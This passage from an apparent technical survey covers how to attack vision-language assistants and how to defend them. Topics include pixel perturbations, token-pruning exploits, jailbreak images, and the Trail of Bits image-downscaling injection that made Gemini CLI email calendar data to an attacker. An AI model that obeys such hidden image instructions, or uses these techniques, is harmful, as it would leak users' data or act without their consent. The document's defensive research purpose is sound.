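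The result also applies to an attacker who controls only part of an image, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. For a given maximum change, attack success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the image's values. These values were chosen at random, and an attacker who can pick the most effective ones may need fewer.

There are several other gaps between Fort's experiments and an assistant that receives images, and they do not all point the same way.

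- Fort's models handled only text and had at most 2.8 billion parameters. The Llama results suggest that newer models are easier to control.
- Fort set the vectors directly, while someone who sends an image can change only its pixels. The vision encoder may be unable to produce the vectors that an attack requires, which would make control harder.
- The 16 bits per number are a nominal precision. If a model responds to only four of them, the attacker is really using about 4 or 5 bits for each output bit and not 16 to 20. Pixels have the same problem, and nothing guarantees that the unused share is equal.
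- Fort demanded exact sequences of random tokens. A real attacker would usually accept any wording that has the same effect, which should take fewer bits.

An earlier experiment by Fort shows that the figure used above could be very different for images. In *Multi-attacks* (2023), a single perturbation moved more than 100 images into arbitrarily chosen classes. The images were 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, so the perturbation consisted of 150,528 numbers, or 1.2 million bits at 8 bits each. Choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each of 100 images takes about 1,000 bits. The attack therefore used about 1,200 input bits per output bit, 60 times the figure above. The true resistance could be much lower, since a single perturbation may be able to control many more images.

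Even with χ = 1,200, an attacker could use a 64 by 64 image to dictate about five tokens, and the image would have to shrink to around 28 by 28 pixels before the attacker controlled less than one. Dictating an exact command of 20 tokens would take 6,400 bits with χ = 20 and 384,000 with χ = 1,200. Recognising what a photo shows took roughly 100,000 bits in the earlier examples, so a budget large enough for that task could exclude the command at the higher χ but not at the lower one. The law alone therefore can't be used to tell whether a safety margin exists until someone measures χ for the assistant in question.

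A token budget constrains an attacker even less. One visual token of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a nominal size of 57,344 bits, enough for an attacker to dictate about 180 output tokens at χ = 20. The image's pixels still set the upper limit.

### Smaller images and smaller changes

Fort's law concerns how much output an attacker can dictate. Older research examines how much an image must change before a classifier mislabels it, and whether that amount depends on the input dimension, the number of separate colour values in the image. If large images are easier to attack, shrinking them might help even without a strict limit on input bits.

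Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, begin with a single neuron connected to all d colour values. Before training, software usually gives its connections random weights with a typical size of 1/√d, so that the output doesn't grow with the number of inputs. Random noise in the pixels mostly cancels out. An attacker can instead raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, all by the same small amount ε. The d contributions then add up to

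d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

In many kinds of deep network, sensitivity also provably grows with the square root of the input dimension, d, before any training. Shrinking a photo from 1000 by 1000 to 64 by 64 pixels divides d by 244, so it should make such a network about 16 times less sensitive.

This advantage depends on how one measures the change. If each of an image's d colour values may change by up to ε, the total change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, can reach ε√d, so larger images allow a larger total change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that a network's sensitivity to a change of fixed total size does not depend on d at initialisation, so the extra vulnerability of large images comes entirely from the larger total change allowed.

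Their experiments used small photos enlarged to between 32 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the networks' vulnerability still grew roughly in proportion to √d. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, weakened this effect and eventually removed it, although the strongest versions also reduced accuracy. They then used real photos of 256 by 256 pixels, and adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness much better at full size than on shrunken versions. Shrinking the images therefore looks like the worse option for anyone who can retrain the model.

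### A theorem that says little about real photos

Shafahi and colleagues look for a limit that applies to every possible classifier. They treat an image with n colour values as a point in an n-dimensional cube, where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. In high dimensions, almost every point in such a cube lies close to any region that fills at least half of it, an effect called concentration of measure. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to "cat", the other labels fill more than half, so almost every "cat" point is close to a point with another label.

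For a random image of a class, the chance that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a total change of at most ε makes it do so, is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This version includes a correction from a later paper. U measures how tightly the images of the class cluster, and it equals 1 if they are spread evenly through the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 2, the chance is above 99.9999%. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the cube is 55 units from corner to corner, so a change of 2 is quite small.

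Real photos are nowhere near evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and almost every random combination of pixels looks like noise. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volume that the images of each class occupy and wrote it as e^(−λn). U is then at least e^(λn), so the bound becomes

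1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ)),

where γ = ε²/n is the mean squared change per colour value. The bound is useful only if γ is larger than about λ/π. In their photos of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels, so γ would have to be about 0.25. That means changing a typical colour value by half the range from black to white, which would destroy the photo. Actual attacks on these networks usually needed a γ of 0.0001 or less. For changes of that size, the formula gives a negative probability, so it says nothing about whether the attack succeeds. Larger images make this worse, as λ had risen to 2.91 at 96 by 96 pixels.

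The theorem therefore can't show that shrinking an image makes it safer. Shafahi and colleagues also prove that enlarging handwritten digits by copying pixels doesn't change how robust the best possible classifier is, for a given change per pixel. In their experiments, the content of the images mattered more than their size. Classifiers of colour photos with 3,072 values were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with 3,136. Shafahi and colleagues do suggest that reducing the input dimension could increase robustness, but only if the images don't become much more tightly clustered and the classifier stays accurate.

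### 192 networks at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested the effect of image size directly. They shrank the same high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained a separate network for each size. They repeated this across three datasets, four architectures and four training or defence methods, for a total of 192 networks. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that produced a wrong answer, and reported the mean squared change that was enough to produce wrong answers on 90% of the images.

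They conclude that attacks become easier as images get larger. The table gives their results for the most robust network at each size as a typical change per colour value, in levels out of 255. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of values gives the total squared change, and the last column shows how much this total grew between the smallest and largest images.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Growth in total squared change |
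|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.5 times |
| Food photos | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 7 times |
| AI-generated images, sorted by generator | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 1.7 times |

Larger images were easier to attack in all three datasets, measured by the change needed per colour value. Measured by the total change needed, the result often reverses, because the large images have 39 times as many values. On food photos, the total squared change rose with image size for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. On AI-generated images, it fell for 7 of the 16, so larger images were easier to attack by either measure for those networks. The difference may arise because tracing an image to its generator probably depends on faint patterns.

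Neither measure is right for every attacker. An attacker who has to hide the changes from a person is limited mainly by how visible the changes are, and the change per colour value is the better guide to visibility. Smaller images offer some protection against this attacker. An attacker who sends the assistant a picture they made themselves may not have to hide anything, in which case neither limit applies.

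The small images were still far from safe. At 64 by 64 pixels, changes of about 2 to 7 levels per colour value fooled even the most robust networks on 90% of the images. Forcing a chosen wrong answer, rather than any wrong answer, took 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change, but that is still at most 13 levels. The networks built on CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, were much easier to fool. Without a defence, a typical change of only half a level was enough to fool the one for food photos at 64 by 64. All of these networks were classifiers, so the figures for a full assistant could differ.

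Very small images may even make classifiers less robust. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized three common sets of small images and attacked classifiers trained at each size. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but with most attacks it was also lower at the smallest sizes. The researchers suspect that the networks had overfitted, or learned accidental details of their training images, since accuracy on normal images fell as well. Robustness did not drop at the smallest sizes under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they consider much stronger than the others. The drop may therefore depend on the attack, but it is a reason to test small inputs instead of assuming they are safe.

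In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a reason why small images are still vulnerable to attack. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a classifier labelled it as, say, a cat with over 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. They then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For a standard network on 32 by 32 colour images, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photos of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. The images that the network classifies as cats thus fill so much of the space that almost any image is close to one of them. The network classified 95% of normal test images correctly, but none of the attacked ones when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

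In a simplified geometric model, the distance from a random image to such a region depends largely on how many directions the region lacks. Shrinking the image removes directions from both the region and the space around it, so it doesn't necessarily increase that distance. At 224 by 224 pixels, a standard network's region spanned about 86% of the directions, a smaller share than at 32 by 32. Across 18 networks, those whose regions spanned fewer directions were more robust. This suggests making networks more robust by changing how they classify images, which shrinking the input doesn't do by itself.

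### A written instruction needs very few bits

An attacker doesn't have to search for clever pixel changes if the assistant can read text in images. The 26-character sentence "Mark this invoice as paid." takes 78 bits at three bits per character, a reasonable rate for compressed English, which is slightly more than three raw pixels hold.

Fort's law does not cover this kind of attack, and high attack resistance does not protect against it. The law describes how many bits it takes to force a model to produce arbitrary tokens, and even Fort's attack on text needed about eight input tokens for each output token. But a written instruction can be shorter than the output it triggers. Five words may set off a long reply or a series of clicks, because the assistant can already do these things and the attacker only has to select one.

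For an assistant that reads documents, a limit on input bits provides no safety margin when the attacker's instruction is shorter than the text the job requires, as it usually is. N(attack) is then smaller than N(job), whatever the value of χ. For example, an invoice with 2,000 characters of text takes about 6,000 bits, so a budget that allows the assistant to read it also leaves room for the 78-bit instruction. A better codec doesn't help, because it shrinks both the invoice and the instruction.

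A budget is more likely to limit an attacker in jobs that involve no reading, such as checking whether a parking space is free. Since a letter needs about five rows of pixels, shrinking the image makes small print illegible, but larger print can remain readable. With 6 pixels per character in each direction, a 64 by 64 image has room for ten lines of ten characters, although many assistants would struggle to read them. The 26-character instruction would fill three lines, more than a quarter of the image's height. The attacker could no longer hide it in a corner, which helps if a person looks at the picture or if the attacker controls only a small sign in the scene.

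Forcing attackers to use large, legible text could be useful in itself, because text-recognition software can find such text and a filter can check it. This works only if the same bit budget also stops attacks that use faint pixel changes, and the results at 64 by 64 pixels give little reason to expect that. The filter also has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. "Mark as paid" could be an attacker's instruction or a note from the accounts department, and it has the same number of bits either way. An assistant that has to read such notes needs a different kind of limit, such as one on what the reading step may pass to the part of the system that makes payments.

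## What happened when reduced inputs were attacked

Long before vision-language models existed, researchers tried to stop adversarial images by reducing the information in the input. These images depend on faint, precisely chosen pixel changes, so shrinking the image, saving it as a JPEG or using fewer colours should erase the attack while leaving the subject recognisable.

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues found that transformations of this kind restored much of a classifier's accuracy on attacked photos. The attackers in those tests didn't know about the defence. A few months later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave attackers that knowledge and broke the same defences.

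Reduced colour depth shows why an attacker's knowledge of the defence matters. Storing each colour value in 3 bits instead of 8 leaves 8 levels, each covering 32 of the original 256. If an attacker raises a value by 2, rounding removes the change in 15 cases out of 16. In the remaining case, the value crosses a boundary and jumps by 32. The average change is still 2, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can pick values just below a boundary, where the defence makes the change 16 times larger.

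Rounding also hides the gradients an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel, because a tiny change usually has no effect on a rounded value. Athalye and colleagues rounded the image when they computed the model's answer but ignored the rounding when they computed the gradient. This approximation was accurate enough to find successful attacks.

### JPEG and resizing against attacks on assistants

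Recent tests on vision-language models show how much these defences achieve against an uninformed attacker. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, altered photos so that a model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's, although the user's text stayed the same. They made the images using one version of MiniGPT-4 and tried them on that model and four others. On everyday photos, the attack succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time without a defence. Averaging their results over the five models gives the following success rates with each defence:

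| Defence | Everyday photos | ImageNet photos | Photos with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| Small random rotation | 17% | 29% | 24% |
| JPEG compression | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Partial views with a correcting prompt | 29% | 39% | 25% |
| Combined answers from randomly masked copies | 1% | 2% | 6% |

JPEG compression stopped most of the attacks, but between 6% and 25% still worked, depending on the model and the photos. The attack wasn't optimised to get past the defences, so an attacker who knew about them could probably do better. But the attack did suppress fine-grained changes to make the images look more natural, which may have helped some attacks survive compression, since JPEG discards fine detail first.

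The defence that worked best was to mask part of the image in each of several copies and combine the model's answers. Because the model has to process every copy, this takes more computation than using the original photo once.

An image budget also can't remove the part of an attack that is in the text. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP unaltered images and the beginning of a reply to continue. The models produced almost no harmful text after the mildest openings, but about 20% of their continuations were harmful after the most toxic ones.

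Kim and colleagues argue that many earlier jailbreak images only strengthened a model's tendency to continue text in the same tone. They instead optimised an image to make the model produce toxic words after harmless ones. One such image worked across five sets of test prompts. Images like these are a better test of an input budget because the image itself has to cause the toxic output. An attack that relies on toxic text could succeed however little of the image reached the model.

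### Small changes reorder the tokens

Token pruning gives an attacker another target, the ranking that determines which tokens the model keeps. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang and colleagues first used random noise to show that this ranking is fragile. They changed the colour values of POPE photos by up to 16 or 32 levels out of 255, and used FastV to discard up to 90% of the visual tokens at the language model's second layer. The noise reduced the accuracy of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL more with pruning than without it, and the loss grew as FastV kept fewer tokens.

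The noise could have damaged the tokens that were kept or changed which ones were kept. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the model the noisy image but pruned its tokens using the ranking from the clean image. Accuracy returned almost to its level on clean images. The noisy tokens still contained what the model needed, so most of the extra loss in accuracy came from keeping the wrong ones.

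They then designed an attack to exploit this. It changes only the patches that the model ranks as least important, so that their tokens displace the ones the answer depends on. Without pruning, later layers can still use the displaced tokens. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on POPE when the attack could change colour values by up to 32 levels.

| Tokens kept | Clean images, pruned | Attacked images, pruned | Attacked images, all tokens |
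|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 60.5% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 94.0% | 56.2% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 47.6% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 15.9% | 96.5% |

The last column varies because the researchers made a separate set of attacked images for each pruning level. Guessing on POPE's yes-or-no questions would normally give about 50%, so a model that scored 15.9% was not merely guessing. Possibly the correct answer to most of the tested questions was "yes", and the model answered "no" once it could no longer detect the object.

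Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect by dividing accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones, with and without pruning, and taking the difference between the two ratios. With a fifth of the tokens kept, the difference averaged 47.61 percentage points, compared with 2.36 points for random noise.

The comparison with noise shows that the attack is well targeted, but it doesn't show that pruning makes every attack more damaging. Conventional adversarial images, made for the full model, mostly did slightly less relative damage after pruning. On POPE, they cut LLaVA's accuracy from 97.8% to 12.1% with all tokens, and to 12.7% with a fifth of them. An attacker who has full access to a model and only wants wrong answers therefore hardly needs the model to be pruned.

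The new danger is an image that passes a test with all tokens but fails when some are pruned. For example, a service might prune only when it is busy, so engineers who test a suspicious image at a quiet time could get the right answer and miss the problem.

The researchers also attacked models they could not inspect. They added a border around each photo and optimised the border on another model. It could have any colours and took up about 30% of the patches. The average difference was 29.97 points. A user would probably notice a border that large, although the researchers consider it unobtrusive because it resembles a margin.

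Removing suspicious regions was not a good defence. Deleting the regions that LLaVA ranked highest raised accuracy on attacked images from 34% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 66%. Deleting the regions that Qwen2.5-VL ranked lowest had little effect on clean images, but raised accuracy on attacked ones only to 40%. The two models often rank different regions as unimportant.

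### Failures that appear only after compression

Two studies from September 2026 produced similar failures with much fainter changes and less knowledge of the target. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed colour values by at most 4 levels. Their attack requires only the vision encoder, not the question or the pruning method. They count a failure as compression-specific only if the model answers correctly on the clean image, both with all tokens and compressed, and on the attacked image with all tokens, but wrongly when the attacked image is compressed.

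LLaVA-1.5 was tested on three benchmarks, with the same attacked images used against four ways of cutting image tokens. Of the questions the model answered correctly on clean images both with and without cutting, an average of 20.35% failed under attack only when tokens were cut. This rate rose from 12% with 192 tokens to 16% with 128, 24% with 64 and 29% with 32. With all 576 tokens, the attack made only 6.92% of the correct answers wrong.

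The compression method also mattered. PruMerge, which selects tokens and merges others into them, had an average failure rate of 32%, about twice that of FastV. Its failure rate reached 49% on questions about text in photos with 32 tokens. Merging therefore does not necessarily protect a model from an attack on the ranking.

Li and colleagues also traced the failures to the choice of tokens. For images on which the model had failed after compression, they swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for an equal number of discarded ones. Swaps chosen using the right answer corrected 42.0% of the failures, compared with 17.4% for random swaps. A real defence could not use the right answer, but the experiment confirms that the discarded tokens often contained the missing evidence.

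The proposed defence ranks the tokens in four copies of the image, shifted by up to 7 pixels, and keeps those that rank high on average. Important objects usually stay important after a small shift, but tokens that an attacker has promoted often don't. With VisionZip, this lowered the failure rate from 18.22% to 3.39%. When the attacker optimised the image for all four shifts at once, the rate under the defence rose to 12.70%. As with JPEG and colour reduction, the defence weakened once the attacker accounted for it, but it kept some of its effect.

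In the other study, *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed colour values by at most 2 levels. They used only questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image, so that blind guessing wouldn't hide the damage. With all tokens, the model kept 96.3% of its accuracy on the attacked images. Among the questions it answered correctly in the same three conditions that Li and colleagues used, it got 22.1% wrong when the attacked image was compressed.

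One component of the attack disturbs the ranking, and another keeps the features of important patches close to the originals. When Yan and colleagues used only the component that preserves the features, 14.5% of the answers still became wrong after compression, so disturbing the ranking added only 7.6 points to reach that 22.1%. Much of the fragility seems to be present even when nobody attacks the ranking, as the earlier experiment with random noise also suggests.

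Newer models did no better. Versions of the attack adapted to each model caused failure rates of 46.4% on Qwen3.5-9B and 40.4% on InternVL3.5-8B. These rates are not directly comparable with LLaVA's, because the newer models kept only a ninth or an eighteenth of the tokens. At those budgets, Qwen's accuracy on clean images had already fallen from 89.6% to 65.1%.

After compressing the input, the researchers filled the sequence back up to its original length with copies of the kept tokens. A service that compresses inputs to save computation would leave the sequence short, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than in the experiment.

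Yan and colleagues then tried to detect the attacked images. Feature squeezing, a detector from 2017, transforms an image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. At a setting that flagged 5% of harmless images, it caught only 2.4% of the attacked ones, worse than flagging images at random. It probably did badly because the attack is designed to leave the full model's behaviour unchanged. A detector that monitored activity inside the encoder, the projection and the language model caught 49.7%.

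### Pruning that makes a model refuse more often

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. A language model learns to refuse harmful requests mainly from text. The researchers suggest that visual tokens unlike anything in that text can disrupt what it learned, so discarding the most unusual ones should restore some of the refusals. Their method scores each visual token by its strongest attention link with the last half of the text tokens and discards those with the lowest scores.

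They tested it on three collections of harmful requests. SafeBench prints the request as text on a white background. HADES combines printed text with a generated picture and an adversarial image. MM-SafetyBench puts the harmful part in the picture and keeps the accompanying text harmless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused the following shares of requests:

| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
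|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 19.0% | 8.5% | 33.7% | 20.4% |
| Average pooling | 16.3% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 19.8% |
| FastV | 0.0% | 29.8% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 31.5% | 30.0% | 39.5% | 33.7% |

The average gain was 13.29 points, but the model still complied with or misunderstood most of the requests. On LLaVA-OneVision, the method raised refusals from 15.5% to 24.4%. Average pooling raised them to 21.3% on that model but slightly lowered them on Qwen, so a fixed reduction does not reliably raise or lower refusals.

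The gain of 13.29 points depends on tuning. For each model and benchmark, the researchers used 30% of the examples to choose the best layer and share of tokens to prune, then tested on the rest. In deployment, no one knows which benchmark the next attack will resemble. When the researchers always pruned Qwen at layer 14, the gain on SafeBench was still 11.5 points, but the gain on MM-SafetyBench fell from 5.9 points to 1.9. They don't report the gain at layer 14 for HADES, where pruning worked best at the second layer.

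The choice of layer also seems to matter more than the new scoring rule. FastV normally prunes at the second layer, where it reduced refusals on SafeBench to zero. When Gu and colleagues moved it to the middle layers, refusals rose to 29.5%, compared with 32.5% for their own method. On HADES, the two methods gave nearly the same result even with FastV pruning at the second layer.

Pruning is also a weak defence compared with simply adding a safety instruction to the prompt. One method that does this, AdaShield, raised refusals on SafeBench from 19% to 72% on its own. Adding pruning raised them to 93.8%, but the combination lowered the score on the general benchmark MME by about 4%.

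Reading suffered more. At the setting used for SafeBench, which prunes 75% of the tokens at one layer, Qwen's OCRBench score fell from 861 to 753. Pruning only 25% left the score at 855 and still produced a 25.5% refusal rate. Much of the benefit therefore came with little loss in reading performance, at least on this benchmark.

Gu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the complete pruning rule and changed the image to make the model begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

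| Largest change per colour value | No pruning | Pruning, attacker unaware of it | Pruning, attacker knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 58% | 4% | 12% |
| 32 levels | 62% | 8% | 18% |
| 64 levels | 66% | 10% | 18% |
| No limit | 66% | 14% | 32% |

Knowing the rule made the attack about two to three times as successful, but pruning still stopped at least half of the attacks that worked on the full model. This is the best evidence for pruning as a defence, though it is limited. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used only 50 requests. The search also ended as soon as the reply began with the desired phrase, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded more often.

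### Why both findings can be right

Zhang and colleagues count wrong answers to ordinary questions, while Gu and colleagues mainly count refusals of harmful requests. Discarding a token can remove evidence for an answer or part of an attack, so the same pruning method can make an assistant both less accurate under attack and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

Gu and colleagues' pruning method raised refusals but did not protect the model's accuracy against CAGE, an attack designed for compressed models. In their own test on GQA's questions about everyday photos, the attack lowered accuracy by about 21 points whether the model had all its tokens, used FastV or used their method.

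The layer at which image tokens are cut also matters, because the text tokens have taken in little of the image by the second layer but much of it by the middle layers. In one example, a request to explain how to make counterfeit certificates appeared only in the picture, and the pruned model refused it. The model must have read the request before losing the tokens that showed it.

The effect of pruning also depends on the kind of attack. Jailbreak images made on other models often rely on a delicate pattern of pixel changes that pruning can break. One such attack, FORCE, succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL on 11% of one set of requests and 2.7% of another. FastV and Gu and colleagues' method each reduced both rates to zero. But when the harmful request was printed in plain letters, FastV removed every refusal.

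Gu and colleagues did not test their method against the attack from *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*. Their ranking also relies on attention, so an attacker could probably manipulate it similarly. Downsampling and average pooling have no ranking to manipulate, because they treat every image the same. An engineer who cuts tokens only to save money has a reason to prefer them when the job allows it.

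### Downscaling can reveal hidden instructions

A different weakness of a fixed reduction is that an attacker can predict exactly what it will do. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at the full size the user sees but show written instructions after the software shrinks them for the model.

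In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The hidden text told the assistant to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address, and the assistant did so without asking the user. It was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a default configuration that approved every action automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an assistant from another company.

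The cause is aliasing, which can turn fine stripes into broad ones when software shrinks an image. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, calculates each new pixel from a 4 by 4 block of old ones. If the software shrinks each side by a factor of eight without smoothing the image first, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones but depends on only 16. The other 48 can have any colour without affecting the result. At a factor of sixteen, 94% of the pixels have no effect.

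The 16 pixels aren't weighted equally either, so an attacker can control most of the small image by changing relatively few pixels in the large one. Those changes are hard to see among the pixels that the software ignores. Methods that average every pixel in a block make this attack much harder, because the large image would then have to resemble the small one when seen from a distance.

Trail of Bits nevertheless advise against relying on a safer scaling method, since the attack is not limited to the three methods they exploited. They propose three other measures:

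- Don't shrink images at all, and limit the dimensions of uploads instead.
- If the software has to transform an image, show the user exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs.
- Don't let text in an image start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

A limit on uploads removes the hidden resizing but makes the assistant less convenient. OpenAI's default setting, for example, blocked more than a third of the photos in Vohra and Xu's test. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, which is unlikely when an assistant works through hundreds of screenshots by itself.

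Trail of Bits considers secure design, including the confirmation step, the strongest defence. It is also the only one of the three that covers instructions written in plain sight. Such instructions may have become more dangerous as models have become better at reading text. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which included many older models, an attack that wrote the instruction on the image succeeded only 4% of the time. The demonstrations on Gemini worked because the model could read the text and acted on it.

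### Safety checks need enough detail too

A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the request as harmful. When Gu and colleagues used FastV on Qwen2.5-VL, keyword matching found no refusals on SafeBench. On a stricter check, with GPT-5 mini judging the replies, clear refusals fell from 20.3% to 3.5%. PDrop, which discards tokens in several stages, reduced LLaVA-OneVision's refusals, as found by keyword, from 16.4% to zero.

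Not all of the other replies were harmful. The judge separately scored answers showing that the model had misunderstood the request, and these did not count as refusals. Refusals may therefore have fallen partly because the model could no longer read the text. Unreadable text offers little protection, because an attacker can print the same request in larger letters.

A separate moderation filter can fail in the same way if it receives a smaller image than the assistant does. The effect is easy to calculate for ASCII art, in which many small characters form a larger picture or word. Suppose a screenshot 4000 pixels wide contains a threat in large letters, each 56 pixels tall and built from seven rows of characters that are 8 pixels tall.

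If the filter shrinks the screenshot to 224 pixels wide, each large letter is about 3 pixels tall, but a letter needs roughly five rows of pixels to be legible. Newer Claude models shrink a 4000 by 3000 image to only 2212 pixels wide, which leaves the same letter 31 pixels tall. The assistant could therefore read the threat when the filter could not. By the five-row estimate, the filter would need an image at least 357 pixels wide, or 714 if the letters were half as tall.

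Giving the filter the full-size original would solve this problem but not the one Trail of Bits found, where the original looks harmless and the instruction appears only after the image is shrunk. The filter therefore has to check the same reduced image the assistant receives, at a resolution high enough for the filter to detect what it is meant to catch.

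## Passing on only a few typed values

The input needed to read an invoice is large enough to easily fit a written instruction, but the part of the system that acts on the invoice rarely needs the whole image. To file an expense claim, it needs a few facts from the receipt. If the limit applies to the reading step's output, the job needs only a few dozen bits, which makes the earlier safety-margin inequality much easier to satisfy.

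This design uses two models. The first reads the untrusted image but cannot take any action, such as making a payment or sending a message. The second can take actions but receives neither the image nor any free text about it.

### From two models to typed values

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this separation for text. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes anything an attacker might have written. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the controller stores the email under a variable name, has the quarantined model summarise it and stores the summary under another name. The privileged model handles only the names, so it can tell the controller to show the user the summary without reading it.

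Hidden variables don't help when the next step depends on their content. An assistant can't decide whether to open the calendar without knowing whether an email asks for a meeting. Willison allowed one exception for such cases, in which the privileged model may receive a category from a fixed list after the controller has checked that the output is on the list.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turned this exception into a general rule. They rank types by how much information each can carry, from a yes or no, through a choice from a list, to free text. A security policy can then block free text from an untrusted email but let a yes or no from the same email affect an action, because a yes or no limits the attacker's influence to 1 bit. However, they ran their benchmarks without the mechanism that enforces the types.

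### Three tasks with typed values

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a channel in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. It may also return short lists of these. The three tasks used only text, but the channel would work the same way for an image.

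- **Shopping.** The assistant had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The attacker added a fake legal warning to a review to drive the assistant away from the right product. In the defended version, the quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, for support and relevance, and the acting model received the medians.
- **Scheduling.** The assistant arranged a meeting by email, and the attacker replied with a demand for the user's calendar. The acting model received only a list of time slots.
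- **Fixing bugs.** The attacker added a request for an unrelated file to a bug report. The acting model received the bug's category, the relevant files and line numbers, and a repair plan written by another model that had not seen the report.

| Task | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
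| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each test used one fixed attack text, so the zeros alone are weak evidence. The stronger argument is that nothing the attacker writes can reach the acting model as text.

The defence barely reduced performance in the first two tasks, where a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the assistant needs. In the third, it reduced the number of bugs fixed from 123 to 81 out of 180. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of the explanations in bug reports, which a category and line numbers can't replace.

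### A receipt in 43 bits

The capacity of a typed channel is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages it allows. For a photographed receipt, the channel might allow the following values.

| Field | Permitted values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.00 to 9,999.99, or 1,000,000 values | 19.9 |
| Currency | one of 180 | 7.5 |
| Date | any day in the past ten years, or 3,652 values | 11.8 |
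| Category | one of 16 | 4.0 |
| Total | | about 43 |

A 200-word description has about 1,200 characters, or 3,600 bits at three bits per character. If an attacker can use any of the 95 printable characters instead of normal English, the capacity rises to about 7,900 bits. The typed channel is therefore 80 to 180 times narrower than the description. The reading model can still receive the photo at full resolution, so the small print stays legible.

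The 43 bits apply to one set of answers, and repeated questions add to the total. An assistant that asked for a shop's name letter by letter would rebuild free text out of permitted choices. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the untrusted parts of web pages and limits such questions. The acting model may ask a quarantined model about each hidden element at most five times, and a list may have at most ten options. Five choices from ten options carry 16.6 bits.

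Numbers also need limits because a 20-digit number can carry 66 bits. Nikolić and colleagues therefore require a minimum and a maximum for every numerical answer. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because an attacker could encode text in a long series of numbers.

### Why the type matters as well as the bit count

A low bit count does not by itself make a channel safe. "Reject all" has ten characters, or about 30 bits, which is less than the receipt channel's 43, but a model could read it as an instruction. The bug-fixing channel can carry far more bits than the receipt channel without letting the attacker write instructions. In a project with 4,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each, a file number, two line numbers and one of eight roles take about 35 bits. Five such entries, plus the bug's category and expected difficulty, take about 180 bits, more than twice the 78 bits of "Mark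 this invoice as paid."

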